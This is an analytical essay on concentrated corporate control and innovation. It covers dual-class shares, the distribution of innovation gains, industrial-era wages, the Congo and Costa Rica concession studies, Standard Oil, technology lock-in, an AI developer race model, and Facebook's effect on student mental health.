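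Sonnenfeld and Tian defend dual-class shares partly by citing people who have used them, including Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway, Michael Dell, and Page and Brin at Alphabet. They argue that critics ignore how much exceptional individuals achieve, and that extra votes allowed some of these people to make bets that took a decade to pay off. That is plausible, since a board facing impatient shareholders might well have cancelled some of those bets. But a list of famous successes can't show how often protected founders succeed, and the summary printed with their article acknowledges many examples of entrenched failure.

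Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, object mostly to how long founders keep control. A founder may be the best person to run a company when it lists, but may matter less once the original vision has succeeded or failed and the market has changed. Founders also often sell shares but keep the votes, which widens the gap between their voting power and their ownership stake.

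A founder may keep control even when giving it up would make the company more valuable. For example, a founder might own 10% of the shares and value being in charge at 3% of the company's current worth. If giving up control would raise the company's value by 20%, the founder's shares would gain only 2% of that worth, so the founder keeps control and the other shareholders miss out on a gain of 18%. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore want the extra votes that give founders control to expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless independent shareholders extend them.

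Three-year returns can't settle this argument because the predicted harm comes later. It is better to look at how the value of dual-class companies changes with age. In *The Life Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste use the argument to make predictions about Q, a company's market value relative to the cost of its assets. The longer a dual-class company has been listed, the less it should benefit from its founder's vision and the greater the conflict of interest should be. Both changes should lower its Q relative to that of other companies.

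The earlier studies they list fit this pattern reasonably well. Several older ones found lower valuations for dual-class companies in general, while newer work found higher valuations for those that were young or growing fast. The rise in share prices after founders' deaths at listed companies also fits. But these studies use different samples and periods, and the effect of ageing under founder control is hard to separate from the effect of ageing on companies generally.

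*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* reviews the literature up to September 2026 and finds the evidence on how dual-class shares affect company value still inconclusive. In its own data on American listings since 2000, chief executives of dual-class companies did not stay in office longer than those of other companies. This counts against the claim that extra votes mainly keep bad managers in place, but the result is an average, so we can learn little from it about a founder whom nobody else can dismiss.

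The review also describes a theory that dual-class shares make a controller easier to replace. An owner usually knows more about the company than a buyer does, and can use this to hold out for a high price. With ordinary shares, a buyer has to purchase a large part of the company to take control, so the two sides have more to bargain over. With supervoting shares, a small block carries control, so a sale is easier to agree. The theory applies to founders who would sell to a better manager at the right price, but not to those who want to be in charge for its own sake.

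On the whole, the evidence gives shareholders some reason to accept founder control at a young technology company, but much less reason to accept it permanently. I don't think it supports a stronger conclusion.

### Who gets the value of an innovation?

Even a clear answer for shareholders would leave out most of the people a company affects. Share returns exclude the benefit customers get beyond what they pay, and any harm to people who never bought the product. Ethyl's investors, for example, did very well out of leaded petrol, which also harmed people who didn't buy it. Share returns also include profit from overcharging customers, which transfers wealth rather than creating it.

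*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) estimates that about 2.2% of the value of innovation goes to innovators, a figure first published in a 2004 working paper. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) quotes the economist Don Boudreaux, who interprets this to mean that society pays $2.20 for every $100 of benefit.

Nordhaus looked at American businesses from 1948 to 2001, and asked how far gains in productivity had led to higher profits rather than lower prices. A simplified version of his model shows why the share is so small. Suppose an innovation saves society S dollars a year for ever. The innovator keeps a fraction α of the saving at first, but this erodes at a rate λ each year as others copy the idea. With a discount rate of r, the total saving is worth S/r today and the innovator's profits are worth αS/(r + λ). The innovator's share is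 therefore

α × r/(r + λ)

Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially capture about 7% of the benefit from an innovation, and that this fraction shrinks by about 20% a year. With a discount rate of 9%, their share of the total benefit over time comes to 2.2%. Most of the benefit goes to customers because competitors catch up and prices fall.

Defenders of great fortunes can misuse the estimate that innovators keep 2.2% of the value they create. They can divide a founder's $100 billion fortune by 2.2% and conclude that the founder created about $4.5 trillion of value, nearly all of it for other people. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, for several reasons.

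Nordhaus estimated an average for the whole economy, and the share must vary a lot between innovations. The 2.2% rule is most wrong for the companies that worry people, those protected from competition. Such a company keeps more of the value it creates and leaves less for everyone else. Yet if its founder's fortune doubles because the company has raised its prices, the founder's estimated benefit to society doubles too.

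A fortune also differs from the profits that Nordhaus measured. It depends on what investors expect the company to earn, and it can include gains from luck, subsidies or users' difficulty in leaving a network that all their friends use. It belongs to one person, even though thousands of employees and many earlier scientists may have contributed to the innovation.

The estimate also leaves out harm to third parties. Midgley expected leaded petrol to earn about $36 million a year. Dividing that by 2.2% would imply a social benefit of about $1.6 billion a year, but other additives worked about as well, and leaded petrol harmed millions of children. Nordhaus was measuring how the gains from higher productivity are divided, so his result should not be read as a measure of welfare.

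Simultaneous invention creates one more problem. If an innovation was worth $4.5 trillion but a rival would have produced the same thing a year later, the founder only brought it forward by a year. At a discount rate of 9%, that year is worth about 8% of the total, or roughly $375 billion. This is still far more than the founder's $100 billion, so the problem doesn't defeat the defence of founders on its own. But more than nine-tenths of the original figure was not due to the founder.

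The evidence still supports the general claim that most of the measured gains from innovation go to people other than innovators. That is a good reason to want innovation and a reason to be careful about rules that would slow it down, but it is much weaker evidence for leaving any particular founder in control.

Shill (2023) describes companies with dual-class shares, like Google and Facebook, as "human beings in the guise of corporations". He thinks this share structure harms society in ways that founders and investors ignore when they bargain privately, and he looks for ways to reduce the harm while keeping the structure useful to both sides.

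### Schumpeter's defence of large firms

Joseph Schumpeter gave the classic argument for tolerating powerful companies in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought that competition from new products and methods mattered far more than the price competition by which economists had largely judged markets, because it could destroy an established firm rather than only reduce its profits. He called this process creative destruction. He argued that large firms can pay for research and survive expensive failures, and that the hope of a temporary monopoly gives them a reason to try. Breaking them up or capping their profits might therefore lower prices today but leave everyone poorer later.

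Kenneth Arrow gave the main reply in 1962. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and a new product would earn $150 million but make the old one worthless. The monopolist would gain only $50 million a year by introducing it, while a newcomer would gain the full $150 million. The newcomer therefore has a stronger reason to innovate, and the monopolist may prefer to delay. But a monopolist that expects a newcomer to arrive anyway has much more reason to introduce the product first, so its incentive to innovate depends a good deal on whether newcomers can enter the market.

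Both sides of this argument focus on how much innovation happens. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson add that whoever directs a technology also influences whether workers share in its gains. Schumpeter was defending large firms rather than the founders who run them. He expected big companies to turn innovation into routine work for teams of trained specialists, and the individual entrepreneur to gradually become unnecessary.

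## Did concentrated control of earlier industries leave lasting harm?

Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* (2023) is a history of who has gained from new technology over the past thousand years. They argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that wages eventually rise whenever machines let an economy produce more.

Acemoglu and Johnson start from the premise that a technology can develop in several directions, some much better for workers than others. Employers compete for workers when an extra worker would add a lot to output, and that extra output can fall even while output per worker rises sharply. Suppose ten weavers make 100 metres of cloth a day. A better loom that lets each of them make 20 metres doubles what an eleventh weaver would add, so employers will compete for weavers. A machine that makes 200 metres with two people watching it raises output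 per worker tenfold, but a third person would add almost nothing. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) argues that automation can still raise wages if it also creates new tasks for people or leads to enough hiring in related industries.

They then claim that a small elite usually picks the direction, based on its own vision of what the technology is for. Other people often go along because they admire the elite's earlier successes. One of the book's main examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, who led the building of the Suez Canal, which has no locks. In 1879 he persuaded an international congress to back a canal without locks at Panama, although some engineers objected that the terrain was unsuitable. His company collapsed in 1889, after about 22,000 people had died, and the Americans later finished the canal with locks. His choice clearly mattered, although disease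 would have killed many of the workers on any design, because nobody yet knew that mosquitoes spread yellow fever and malaria. Johnson told Le Moel that the vision that shapes technology is "absolutely decisive", and he had today's technology leaders in mind.

The last premise is that gains spread widely only when other people have countervailing power, meaning enough strength to redirect the technology or demand a share. This power can come from unions, votes, courts or rival firms. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson direct with the economist David Autor, argues that even if AI creates new tasks for workers, they will need political and bargaining power to secure a share of the gains.

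The word "only" makes this a strong claim, since a period in which gains spread widely while workers stayed weak would count against it. Economists have argued most over the case of Britain during the industrial revolution.

### Did British workers gain from the factories?

Handloom weavers fared worst. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, which at first raised demand for weavers. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts their weekly pay at about 6 shillings in 1770 and 23 shillings in 1805. Then the power loom spread, and by 1830 their pay had fallen back to 6 shillings. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

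The economist David Ricardo had believed that machines would necessarily benefit workers. He changed his mind after seeing the weavers' living standards collapse, according to the MIT Stone Center (2026). Acemoglu and Johnson say only that the textile industry was the likely reason he changed his mind.

Weavers were a small part of the workforce. For workers as a whole, Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. He named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners.

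Allen's 12% comes from an index by Charles Feinstein. Later estimates by Gregory Clark, and by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, are considerably more optimistic. Crafts collects these and adds a newer estimate of output.

| Growth in Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's earnings with Allen's prices | 18% |
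| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

By Clark's figure, wages kept up with output, so there was no pause to explain. Allen replies that Clark's price index is worse than Feinstein's in some respects, and that wages pause for part of the period even in Clark's series. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the optimistic estimates.

Crafts has a different objection, which concerns prices. Labour's share of national income is

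(w/p) ÷ (Y/L)

where w is the money wage, p is the price of what the economy produces, and Y/L is output per worker. If wages rise by 12% and output per worker by 46%, labour's share falls by nearly a quarter. But this holds only if the wage figure uses the price of what workers produce, and Allen used the price of what they bought. The two prices moved apart, because Britain was exporting cotton cloth that got cheaper every year, while its workers spent much of their pay on food.

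Adjusted for the prices of what workers produced, which are the right prices for a comparison with output, wages rose by 39.8% between 1770 and 1840. Output per worker rose by 43.9%, while workers' purchasing power rose by only 27.1%. On these figures, labour's share of national income rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4%. The share going to profits also rose, but Crafts finds that this came at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 21.8% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860. Foreign customers presumably gained too, from cheaper cloth.

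Crafts's argument about shares seems stronger. But what workers could buy matters more for welfare, and on his figures it rose by less than 12% in the fifty years to 1820.

The average worker may well have been better off than without the factories, even while getting little of what they made possible. Britain's population was growing by about 1.1% a year, and Crafts estimates that the economy before industrialisation could have supported less than half that rate without wages falling. Without industrialisation, the extra people would have cut wages by about a quarter by 1820.

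### Why did wages eventually rise?

Allen explains why wages lagged behind productivity without referring to workers' power. New technology needed a lot of capital for mills and for houses and infrastructure in the growing cities, and employers could not easily use more labour instead. Capital was therefore scarce, and the rate of profit doubled to more than 20%. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity.

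Allen tested this with a model of the whole economy. It reproduces the stagnation of wages and their later rise, although he fitted it only to the income shares of 1770 and 1860. If population growth is removed from the model, the stagnation disappears. Without faster technical progress, inequality stays constant, but the economy doesn't grow. Allen concludes that wages could not have kept up with productivity in the early decades, because profits were paying for the investment.

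If Allen is right, gains spread without anyone forcing the owners to share them, so the last premise of *Power and Progress* is too strong. A union that won higher wages in 1810 might even have delayed the recovery. But Allen's model assumes that employers pay workers what an extra worker adds to output. This rules out bargaining power, so the model's good fit can't show that bargaining power was unimportant.

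Workers' growing power explains the later catch-up of wages with output better than it explains the first rise in wages. Real wages grew by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, before most working men could vote and before the Trade Union Act of 1871 gave unions secure legal status. Workers had gained some power by 1860, because Parliament had lifted its ban on unions in 1824 and limited the hours of women and young people in textile mills in 1847. Between 1860 and 1900, workers gained both votes and stronger unions, and real wages grew by 1.61% a year, faster than output per worker at 1.03%.

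In those later decades, cheap American grain also lowered the price of food, and millions of people emigrated, which made the remaining workers scarcer. Allen thinks both helped but that neither was decisive. Crafts adds that there was not much to share before 1830, because the famous inventions spread slowly. Steam power added only about 0.02% a year to labour productivity between 1800 and 1830, compared with 0.41% between 1850 and 1870.

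Britain's cotton industry is a poor test of the claim about a narrow elite's vision. Hundreds of competing mill owners adopted the power loom because it was cheaper, and none of them could have stopped its spread. Richard Arkwright, the nearest thing the industry had to a dominant founder, lost his main patents in 1785. Control was concentrated in politics, in a Parliament that few people could vote for and that had banned unions outright in 1799. The weavers did suffer lasting losses, since a man who learned the trade at its peak in 1805 never earned as much from it again, but it would be hard to blame those losses on concentrated control of the industry.

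### Rubber in the Congo Free State

Comparing places just inside a company's territory with places just outside it comes closer to isolating the effect of who controlled an industry than national averages do, because averages mix that effect with everything else that was going on. If officials drew the boundary for reasons unrelated to local conditions, the two sides should have been alike before the company arrived, and the company probably caused any sudden difference at the boundary. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

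King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In 1892, soon after the pneumatic tyre made rubber valuable, he gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect it in large parts of the north. He was the majority owner of both. No technology founder today has comparable power, because Leopold controlled the government as well as the companies.

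Europeans knew little about the interior, so the contracts defined the two territories by river basins. In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, Lowes and Montero found that the land on either side of the borders was similar in rainfall, soil and disease risk. The borders also don't follow ethnic boundaries or any modern political border.

The companies demanded about 4 kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks, which in one area took about ten days to collect. Armed sentries, mostly from other parts of Congo, whipped, imprisoned or killed people who fell short. They killed or replaced chiefs who would not enforce the quotas. In July 1902, the sentries around a single post were holding 44 chiefs prisoner. Historians estimate that about 10 million people, half the population, died in Congo as a whole between 1880 and 1920, though this can only be a rough figure. The companies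 left in 1906, with the rubber nearly exhausted and European opinion turning against them.

Using household surveys from 2007 and 2014, Lowes and Montero found that, a century later, people just inside the old concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, in an area where the average was about five. They were also about 26% less wealthy on an index of household possessions, and women and children were shorter for their age. The estimates are imprecise, and the gap in schooling could be anywhere from a couple of months to more than two and a half years. Younger people inside the concessions were not catching up with those outside.

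Lowes and Montero think fourteen years of forced labour did lasting harm partly because of what the companies did to village government. They asked 520 people in Gemena, a town near the border whose residents mostly came from elsewhere, about their families' home villages. Chiefs inside the old concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they took less responsibility for roads, schools and settling disputes. As far as the records show, nearly all headmen on both sides of the border were hereditary before the concessions. Villages outside seem to have moved towards elections, while many of those inside kept the ruling families that the rubber regime had favoured.

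People from the former concessions also trusted others more and were more willing to share income. The researchers' explanation, which is more speculative, is that villagers learned to rely on each other when their chiefs could not protect them. This may now help ineffective chiefs stay in office, because people expect less from them. Families who moved to Gemena kept the sharing norms but had roughly caught up in schooling and income, so the damage seems to have persisted in the villages rather than among those who left.

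The main objections concern the border and what happened after 1906. The river basins might be poorer for some natural reason, but Lowes and Montero ran the same comparison on Congo's other major basins and mostly found smaller effects. Many of the ablest people may have moved away, although only a great deal of such migration could explain the whole gap. Violence also continued after Belgium took over the colony in 1908, so later rule may have caused some of the damage. *After Red Rubber* documents three cases of this violence from a forest district. If this violence also hurt villages outside the concessions, the comparison understates the total harm.

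### Bananas in Costa Rica

In 1884 Costa Rica gave Minor Keith, an American contractor, a large area of undeveloped land in exchange for finishing a railway. He planted bananas along the track to feed his workers, realized he could export them, and in 1899 helped found the United Fruit Company. The company came to hold almost 9% of the country. Its workers had to live on its plantations, where it was the only employer until it left in 1984.

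The company chose most of its land for being flat, so most of its boundary can't be used for a fair comparison. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020), in *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, found a much better stretch near the Caribbean coast. A 1904 law settled a dispute over land there by drawing the boundary along a river. Splitting existing plots would have been expensive, so the actual boundary followed their edges instead, which left similar land on both sides. The law also barred the company from buying the land on the government's side.

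In 1973, households just inside the company's territory were 29% less likely to be poor than households just outside, and only 56% of the gap had closed by 2011, nearly three decades after the company left. These figures were 26% and 63% in Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten's 2019 draft, so the sizes depend somewhat on the analysis. Méndez and Van Patten still found a positive and lasting effect in the published article (2022).

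The company had built schools, hospitals and roads, and it sometimes spent twice as much per pupil or patient as the government did. According to its own reports, it did this because workers kept leaving, often for the coffee harvest, which paid well. In 1925 managers wrote that they would have to "take an interest in our people" to keep them, and recommended schools, gardens and entertainment for families.

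Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten tested this explanation by comparing places within the company's land. Workers had better alternatives where the surrounding land suited coffee. An outside wage one percentage point higher in 1973 was associated with a 7% lower chance of household poverty in 2000 and 2011.

They also built a model of the Costa Rican economy, in which the company raised the country's welfare by 2.9%. The company was a monopsonist, the only buyer of labour in its area, so it kept wages low and compensated people largely with schools and hospitals. In the model, it would have lowered welfare by 6% if workers had found it half as easy to move. That loss is simulated, but it is consistent with the evidence from coffee.

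### Why did one company do lasting damage and the other lasting good?

Both Leopold's companies and United Fruit had exclusive control over a territory and answered to owners on another continent. So concentrated control alone can't explain why their effects were so different.

The biggest difference between the Congo companies and United Fruit was whether workers could leave. The Congo companies counted the men in each village and held chiefs responsible for those who went missing, so they could get labour without offering anything for it. United Fruit's workers could leave, so the company had to persuade them to stay.

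The crops also mattered. Collecting wild rubber needed almost no investment or training, and the companies could strip the vines and leave. A banana plantation needed railways and about 150 permanent workers per 324-hectare farm. A company that expects to stay for decades has some reason to care about its workers' health. Leopold's companies were in a hurry because the vines were running out and rubber plantations elsewhere would soon compete with them.

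Costa Rica also had a government separate from the company. It won back land in 1904 and kept the company from buying it again. In Congo, Leopold owned most of the companies and commanded the army that supported them, so no independent authority could restrain them.

The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much each difference contributed. The strongest evidence is on workers' ability to leave, because it also holds within United Fruit's own land. It supports what Acemoglu and Johnson argue about countervailing power, although these workers' power came from being able to take another job rather than from a union or a vote.

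The Costa Rican result is also narrow, because it compares neighbouring households in one country and leaves out what United Fruit did to politics elsewhere. In the 1970s the company admitted paying a bribe in Honduras to lower a tax on bananas. It also lobbied against the Guatemalan government, which had taken some of its land. The CIA helped overthrow that government in 1954, though historians disagree about how much the company's interests mattered in that decision. Poverty figures also don't measure domination, which may be a harm in itself. A family can have a better school and still depend on one company for its job, its house and its doctor.

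### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. Its share of American refining grew from perhaps 10% that year to 90% by about 1880.

Standard Oil gained control of its industry partly by buying its rivals. Early in 1872 it joined a scheme with the railways, the South Improvement Company, that would have given members a discount on their own freight and a payment for every barrel their rivals shipped. Public anger ended the scheme before it carried any oil. But within a few weeks Standard had bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland, many of whom must have wondered whether they could survive if the scheme went ahead.

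As Standard grew, the price of kerosene for lamps fell from about 26 cents a gallon in 1870 to about 8 cents in 1885. Cheaper crude oil accounts for roughly 7 of those 18 cents, since crude fell from about $3.86 to 88 cents per 42-gallon barrel over the same years. Rockefeller's defenders give him much of the credit for the lower kerosene price, and Standard's big refineries and pipelines explain part of the remaining drop. But other refiners were also finding cheaper methods, and we can't observe what they would have charged if Standard had not bought them.

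Economists still disagree about how Standard treated the rivals it didn't buy. Ida Tarbell's 1904 history of the company made it notorious for selling below cost to ruin them. John McGee went through the trial record in 1958 and found little evidence of this. He argued that it would have made no sense, because a company with 90% of the market loses nine times as much as all its rivals together when everyone sells below cost. His argument is weaker if the company can limit its price cuts to towns where it has a competitor. In 2007 James Dalton and Louis Esposito returned to the same record and found considerable evidence of predatory pricing. Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argued in 1996 that Standard's real advantage was in transport. They said it helped the railways maintain a cartel, and the railways charged its rivals more in return.

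Standard's money also reached politicians. In 1908 the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst made public letters from John Archbold, who was then running the company, about payments to Joseph Foraker, a serving senator from Ohio. Foraker said they were legal fees, but the scandal ended his Senate career. Political influence didn't save the company, but its breakup came nearly two decades after its first serious court defeat. In 1892 an Ohio court ordered Standard's Ohio company to leave the trust through which the partners ran the business. They regrouped under a New Jersey holding company, which the US Supreme Court broke up in 1911.

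Rockefeller had stopped running the company more than ten years earlier, and he had never owned much more than a quarter of it. Its dominance evidently didn't depend on his being in charge. The problem was mainly that one company dominated the industry, and the remedy dealt with that.

The court split Standard Oil into 34 companies. Each shareholder received a proportionate stake in all of them, so at first the same people owned the whole group. The new companies mostly kept to their own territories. Their share prices rose sharply, which made Rockefeller richer.

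William Burton, a chemist at Standard's Indiana company, had developed a process that roughly doubled the petrol from a barrel of crude, but the directors in New York had refused to pay for a plant, partly because they feared explosions. The Indiana company's own directors approved the plant soon after the break-up, and the process was in use by 1913. This is a small but clear example of what Acemoglu and Johnson have in mind, since the direction of a technology changed once a different group could decide. The New York directors might have agreed eventually, as cars made petrol more valuable.

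The break-up's effect on competition is less clear. Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about 65% by 1911, because new oil fields in Texas had supplied rivals such as Gulf and Texaco. Some historians therefore think the court only hastened a decline that was already under way. William Comanor and F. M. Scherer argued in 1995 that the break-up did help competition, by comparing oil with steel. The Supreme Court left US Steel whole in 1920, and they argue that the steel industry became sluggish while oil stayed vigorous. The comparison is useful, though the two industries faced very different demand.

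Standard Oil's rivals and their towns suffered losses, but it is hard to find damage from its dominance that outlasted the break-up on a scale close to that of the damage in Congo. The best-documented lasting harm from the American oil industry of this period came after the break-up, from the leaded petrol that Standard Oil of New Jersey, the largest of the 34 successor companies, helped bring to market.

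## Does fast rollout make harm harder to undo?

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, used leaded petrol to show how a society can lose control of a technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what people now call Collingridge's dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Carmakers, for example, had built engines that needed high-octane petrol, and refineries had invested in making it with lead.

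A fast rollout makes harm harder to undo only if researchers don't also discover the harm faster. If a product spreads twice as fast and researchers discover its harms twice as fast, no more people will depend on it when the harms come to light than if it had spread slowly. This is sometimes realistic, because some harms are easier to detect once more people use a product. But if a harm takes ten years to develop in a child, selling the product faster won't make it appear any sooner.

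Foresight may not be enough either. Yandell Henderson warned about leaded petrol in 1925, when it was still fairly cheap to replace, but few people acted. Collingridge had little faith in forecasting and recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing advanced AI, describes a similar dilemma for governments, which risk locking in bad rules if they act early and may lose the chance to act if they wait. It argues that governments should now build the capacity to regulate.

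### How an early lead can last

Debris in orbit is hard to remove for physical reasons, but a product can also become hard to replace because so many people use it. In a 1989 model by the economist Brian Arthur, people choose one after another between two products, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also values a product more when more people already use it. Suppose having your favourite is worth $10 to you and each existing user adds 10 cents to a product's value. Once A leads by more than 100 users, even people who prefer B choose A, so B never gains another customer. Which product wins depends on the order in which people happen to arrive, so the winner may be the worse one.

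A lead of 100 users has the same effect in this model whether it takes a week or ten years to build. So the speed of rollout matters only relative to the pace of a separate process, such as research on whether A is harmful.

The best-known example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with a layout from the 1870s even though August Dvorak had patented a faster one in 1936. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that much of the evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a poorly designed wartime study by the US Navy, in which Dvorak may have been involved. A 1956 study for the federal government found no advantage in retraining typists to use Dvorak's layout. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if an alternative is much better, somebody can usually make money by helping people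 switch.

Not every old standard is a mistake. To show harmful lock-in, we need evidence that people would prefer an alternative but can't switch to it.

A company's lead can be less secure than Arthur's model implies. People join the social network their friends use, which favors the largest one. Yet MySpace was the largest in the United States in 2006, and Facebook overtook it within about three years. But MySpace's users mostly moved to another social network, so society may be much more committed to a kind of product than to the company that sells it.

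### Racing between developers

Rivalry can also make developers hurry. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The "enmity" e measures how much the team minds losing.

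Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's skill, and that the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to cut corners and overtake as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the teams mind losing only half as much, it falls to 60%.

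More teams increase the danger because they shrink the leading team's lead over the second. If each team's skill is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1), which is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's progress.

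Breaking up a leading company could therefore make the race more dangerous, which is a problem for critics of concentration. A different reason to worry about founders is that one who can't bear to lose to a particular rival raises e. But the rush to produce leaded petrol suggests that ordinary commercial rivalry can be enough to make a race dangerous.

This simplified model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that taking more care always slows a team down, and that no customer or court punishes a careless team. These assumptions are more plausible for a single decisive AI system than for a product like Instagram, which a company can keep changing after it launches.

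### When is waiting worth it?

Waiting has a cost, so a slower rollout is better only if society gets something for it. Suppose a technology would be worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case it does 80 of damage in the second period, and everyone who adopted it in the first period is stuck with it. The expected value of adopting now is

10 + 10 − (0.2 × 80) = 4

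Adopting now is therefore better than never adopting. But suppose that one period's wait would reveal whether the harm is real. Society could then adopt the technology only if it was safe, and the expected value of waiting is

0.8 × 10 = 8

So waiting is better, although there is an 80% chance that it will turn out to have been unnecessary.

If the technology would instead be worth 20 in the first period, waiting would give up more. Adopting now would be worth 14, and waiting would still be worth 8. Adopting now is the better choice whenever the first period's gain is above 14. A vaccine during an epidemic could easily exceed that threshold while a photo filter falls below it.

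| What changes in the example | Adopt now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 8 |
| The first period's gain is 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Adopters have a 50% chance of being able to switch back before the damage | 11 | 8 |
| Waiting reveals nothing about the harm | 4 | 0 |
| The adopter bears only a quarter of the damage | 16 | 8 |

Waiting has no value if nobody uses the time to find out about the harm, because society then faces the same bad odds with only one period left to benefit. The last row shows why a company might go ahead when society would want it to wait. A company in a race has even less reason to wait, since a rival may take its customers while it waits.

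*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) develops this argument more fully. In its model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and some sectors that use it will then be unable to switch back. The paper's example is chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning. Society becomes more optimistic about the new technology with each year without a disaster.

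A sector should adopt the new technology when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − h)]

O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, g and h are their growth rates, α is how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the damage it would do there relative to its quality, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from adopting today. On the right, μ is the current probability that the new technology is dangerous, λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is dangerous, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck with the new technology, which equals the old technology's future output plus the new technology's damage minus its output.

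In this model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if its damage would exceed its output. Faster improvement increases the future loss because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. When the damage is small, a technology that improves faster should spread more quickly.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20% chance that the new technology is dangerous. Any disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption when the new one grows by 2.6%, and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8%.

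Private firms follow the same rule but count only the damage that falls on them, so they adopt the technology sooner. In one illustration, a firm loses twice its output when society loses four times that output. With the slower growth rate, the model's formulas imply that about 29% of sectors should have adopted the technology after 30 years, but that about 92% would have adopted it if firms made the decision. The firms in the model have no founders or unusual concentration of control, and they move too early because much of the damage falls on other people.

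The exact numbers of years deserve little weight, because Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the right values are very uncertain. Part of the delay also comes from the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so adopting it early gains almost nothing.

A more important assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many people use the technology. If people can discover a harm only through use, a very slow rollout also delays the discovery. It might then be best to start in a few places and study them closely. Another option is to make companies liable for harm afterwards, which Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* often works better than restricting them in advance. Liability makes a company take damage to others into account, but it works less well when the harm is hard to prove or too large for the company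 to pay for.

### What did Facebook's rollout do to students?

The share of American adults who use social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression*. Most research on its effects has compared heavy users with light users, so it can't show whether social media makes people unhappy or unhappy people use it more.

Facebook's early rollout allows a better comparison. The site started at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when it opened to the general public. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with about 430,000 responses to a national student health survey. It compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at colleges that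 did not yet have it.

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move the median student to about the 53rd percentile for poor mental health. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is roughly 22% of the effect of losing a job. More students also reported that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The most likely explanation seems to be that students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers, since the effects were stronger among students with more reason to do so.

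Facebook reached many selective colleges first, so the order of its rollout wasn't random. The comparison works only if mental health would have changed in the same way at early and late colleges without Facebook. The trends before Facebook's arrival partly support this assumption but can't prove it. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, counts the study among the few in this field with a design that can reveal causes. It also points out that the study concerns "thefacebook", the early version of the site, which had no news feed and which students used on computers rather than phones. The result may be a poor guide to how Instagram affects a 13-year-old today.

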